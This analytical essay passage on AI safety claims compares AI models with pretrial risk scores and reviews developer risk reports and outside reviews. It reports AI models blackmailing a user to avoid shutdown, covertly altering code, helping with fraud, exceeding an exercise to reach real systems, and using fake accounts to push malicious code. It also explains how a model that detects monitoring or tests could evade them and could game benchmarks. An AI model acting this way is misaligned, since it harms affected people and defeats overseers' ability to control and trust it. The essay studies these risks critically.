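Reuse strengthens this argument. Thousands of operators may build on one model, and testing each product with real people would be slow and expensive. A fault in the model can affect all of these products at once, whereas a careless operator mainly harms its own customers. But reuse also limits what a general test can show, as it did for the PSA.

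The most serious argument is that some dangerous behaviour starts in the model. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, in a 2026 report on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describe simulations in which leading models, acting as agents, covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. In earlier simulations by the same project, some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. A judge can see a risk score and override it, but a manager who doesn't know that an agent has altered the code can't override the change, so the chance that a bad output leads to harm is high.

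Similar behaviour has occurred outside simulations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network in a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

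The setting contributed, since the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and the exercise ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. But the setting can't explain everything. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, and when models behave differently in the same exercise, some of the difference must come from the models.

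Four other incidents show how tempting it is to blame a single cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercise and left it connected to the internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked back the letter.

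A correct configuration would have prevented the harm, and a model that stopped when it found signs that the systems were real might have prevented it too. The developer is responsible for both the configuration and the model. Blaming only the misconfiguration uses the system-level argument to excuse the model, much as blaming only judges would excuse a badly built score.

### What one safety claim rests on

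Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed arguments any developer has made that its models are safe enough. It covers models that existed on 15 July 2026, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one that only Anthropic's staff could use. The section on misalignment is about whether a model might misuse its access inside an organisation in ways that make a catastrophe more likely, for example by falsifying safety research or escaping onto outside computers.

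Much of the danger described in that section comes from the developer's own use of its models, so it could arise before any customer has a product. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) criticized many regulatory proposals for failing to address the realities of creating powerful AI safely.

The report covers much more than test results. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reader's summary, explains that Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds and estimates roughly how likely each kind is, how much harm it would do and whether anything would stop it.

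| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view of the danger | Would safeguards stop a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | It exists, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, present only in certain situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

These judgements have three sources of support, one of which is the model itself. Anthropic argues that severe misalignment across most situations would have appeared in its alignment tests, in its training process or in earlier models trained in similar ways.

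Another is safeguards. Anthropic expects a misaligned model to make several harmful attempts, some of which would fall where its monitoring can see them. Suppose a share s of attempts falls under monitoring and the monitor recognises a share q of those. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one of n attempts is

1 − (1 − s × q)ⁿ

With s at 60 percent and q at 30 percent, Anthropic would catch a single attempt only 18 percent of the time, but it would have an 86 percent chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. The calculation fails if the model can tell where the monitoring is, because the model could then act only where it is not monitored. That would make s zero, and Anthropic would catch none of its attempts.

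The argument therefore depends heavily on its remaining support, the models' limited capability. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. The outside summary calls this the most important claim in the report, because many later claims rely on the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is little to observe. Anthropic also argues that a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models can't.

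METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

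The review is therefore weak evidence that the models are aligned. It supports the narrower claim that models with these abilities were unlikely to cause a catastrophe in July 2026, whether or not they were aligned. That conclusion won't carry over to a more capable model. Dane County is a loose parallel, since the PSA may have done no detectable harm there only because bail changed few people's behaviour.

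Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. If so, the safety margin from limited capability may be shrinking.

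### Where the analogy breaks

A judge can ignore a risk score, but an AI agent may send an email or change code without a human making the decision. Such an agent is more like a binding rule, such as Kentucky's automatic release for minor charges, than like advice to a judge. The evidence about judges' overrides therefore matters less for these agents, and the model's own behaviour matters more.

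Monitoring software, restricted computer environments and human approval of important steps can take over part of the judge's role, but they may also repeat some of the judge's weaknesses. Like the hurried judge Esthappan interviewed, an employee who has to approve hundreds of an agent's actions a day may give them little scrutiny. An approval step should count as a safeguard only if someone has measured how often the approvers catch bad actions.

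A risk formula also gives the same answer in a validation study as in court when the facts are the same, whereas an AI model may notice that it is being tested and behave better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models did better in the hacking exercise because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. Only improved training would be a reason to expect better behavior in real use. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. METR had already raised this concern in its March 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6.

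This makes the first half of the extra premise harder to defend for an AI model than for a risk score. COMPAS could be badly calibrated in a new county because its people were different, but the formula could not produce better scores just because Northpointe's researchers were testing it.

Courts also have an advantage in measuring outcomes. Despite the selective labels problem, they have records of thousands of missed hearings and arrests, so researchers can check a score's predictions within a year or two. Developers can make similar checks for common kinds of misbehaviour. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026) cites an OpenAI study from June 2026 that tried to predict a model's behaviour before release by simulating its deployment, using about 1.3 million conversations. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. If the method predicted a behaviour in one message out of 10,000,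 an error of that size would mean a true rate of about one in 15,000 or one in 6,700, which is close enough for many purposes.

The method could not measure rates below about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a behaviour could occur 500 times a day in a product that handles 100 million messages daily. This hardly matters for minor faults, but even one occurrence may be too many for an action that could cause a catastrophe.

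Testing without a single failure doesn't solve the problem. If a behaviour has probability p in each of n independent tests, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the tests leave reasonably open:

p ≈ 3/n

A model that passes 100,000 tests without a failure could still fail about once in 33,000 uses, or 300 times in ten million. Even that estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't recognise them as tests.

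ProPublica could check COMPAS's predictions against arrests, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check predictions against. Developers and reviewers have to reason from capabilities, safeguards and smaller incidents, which well-informed people can weigh differently. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.
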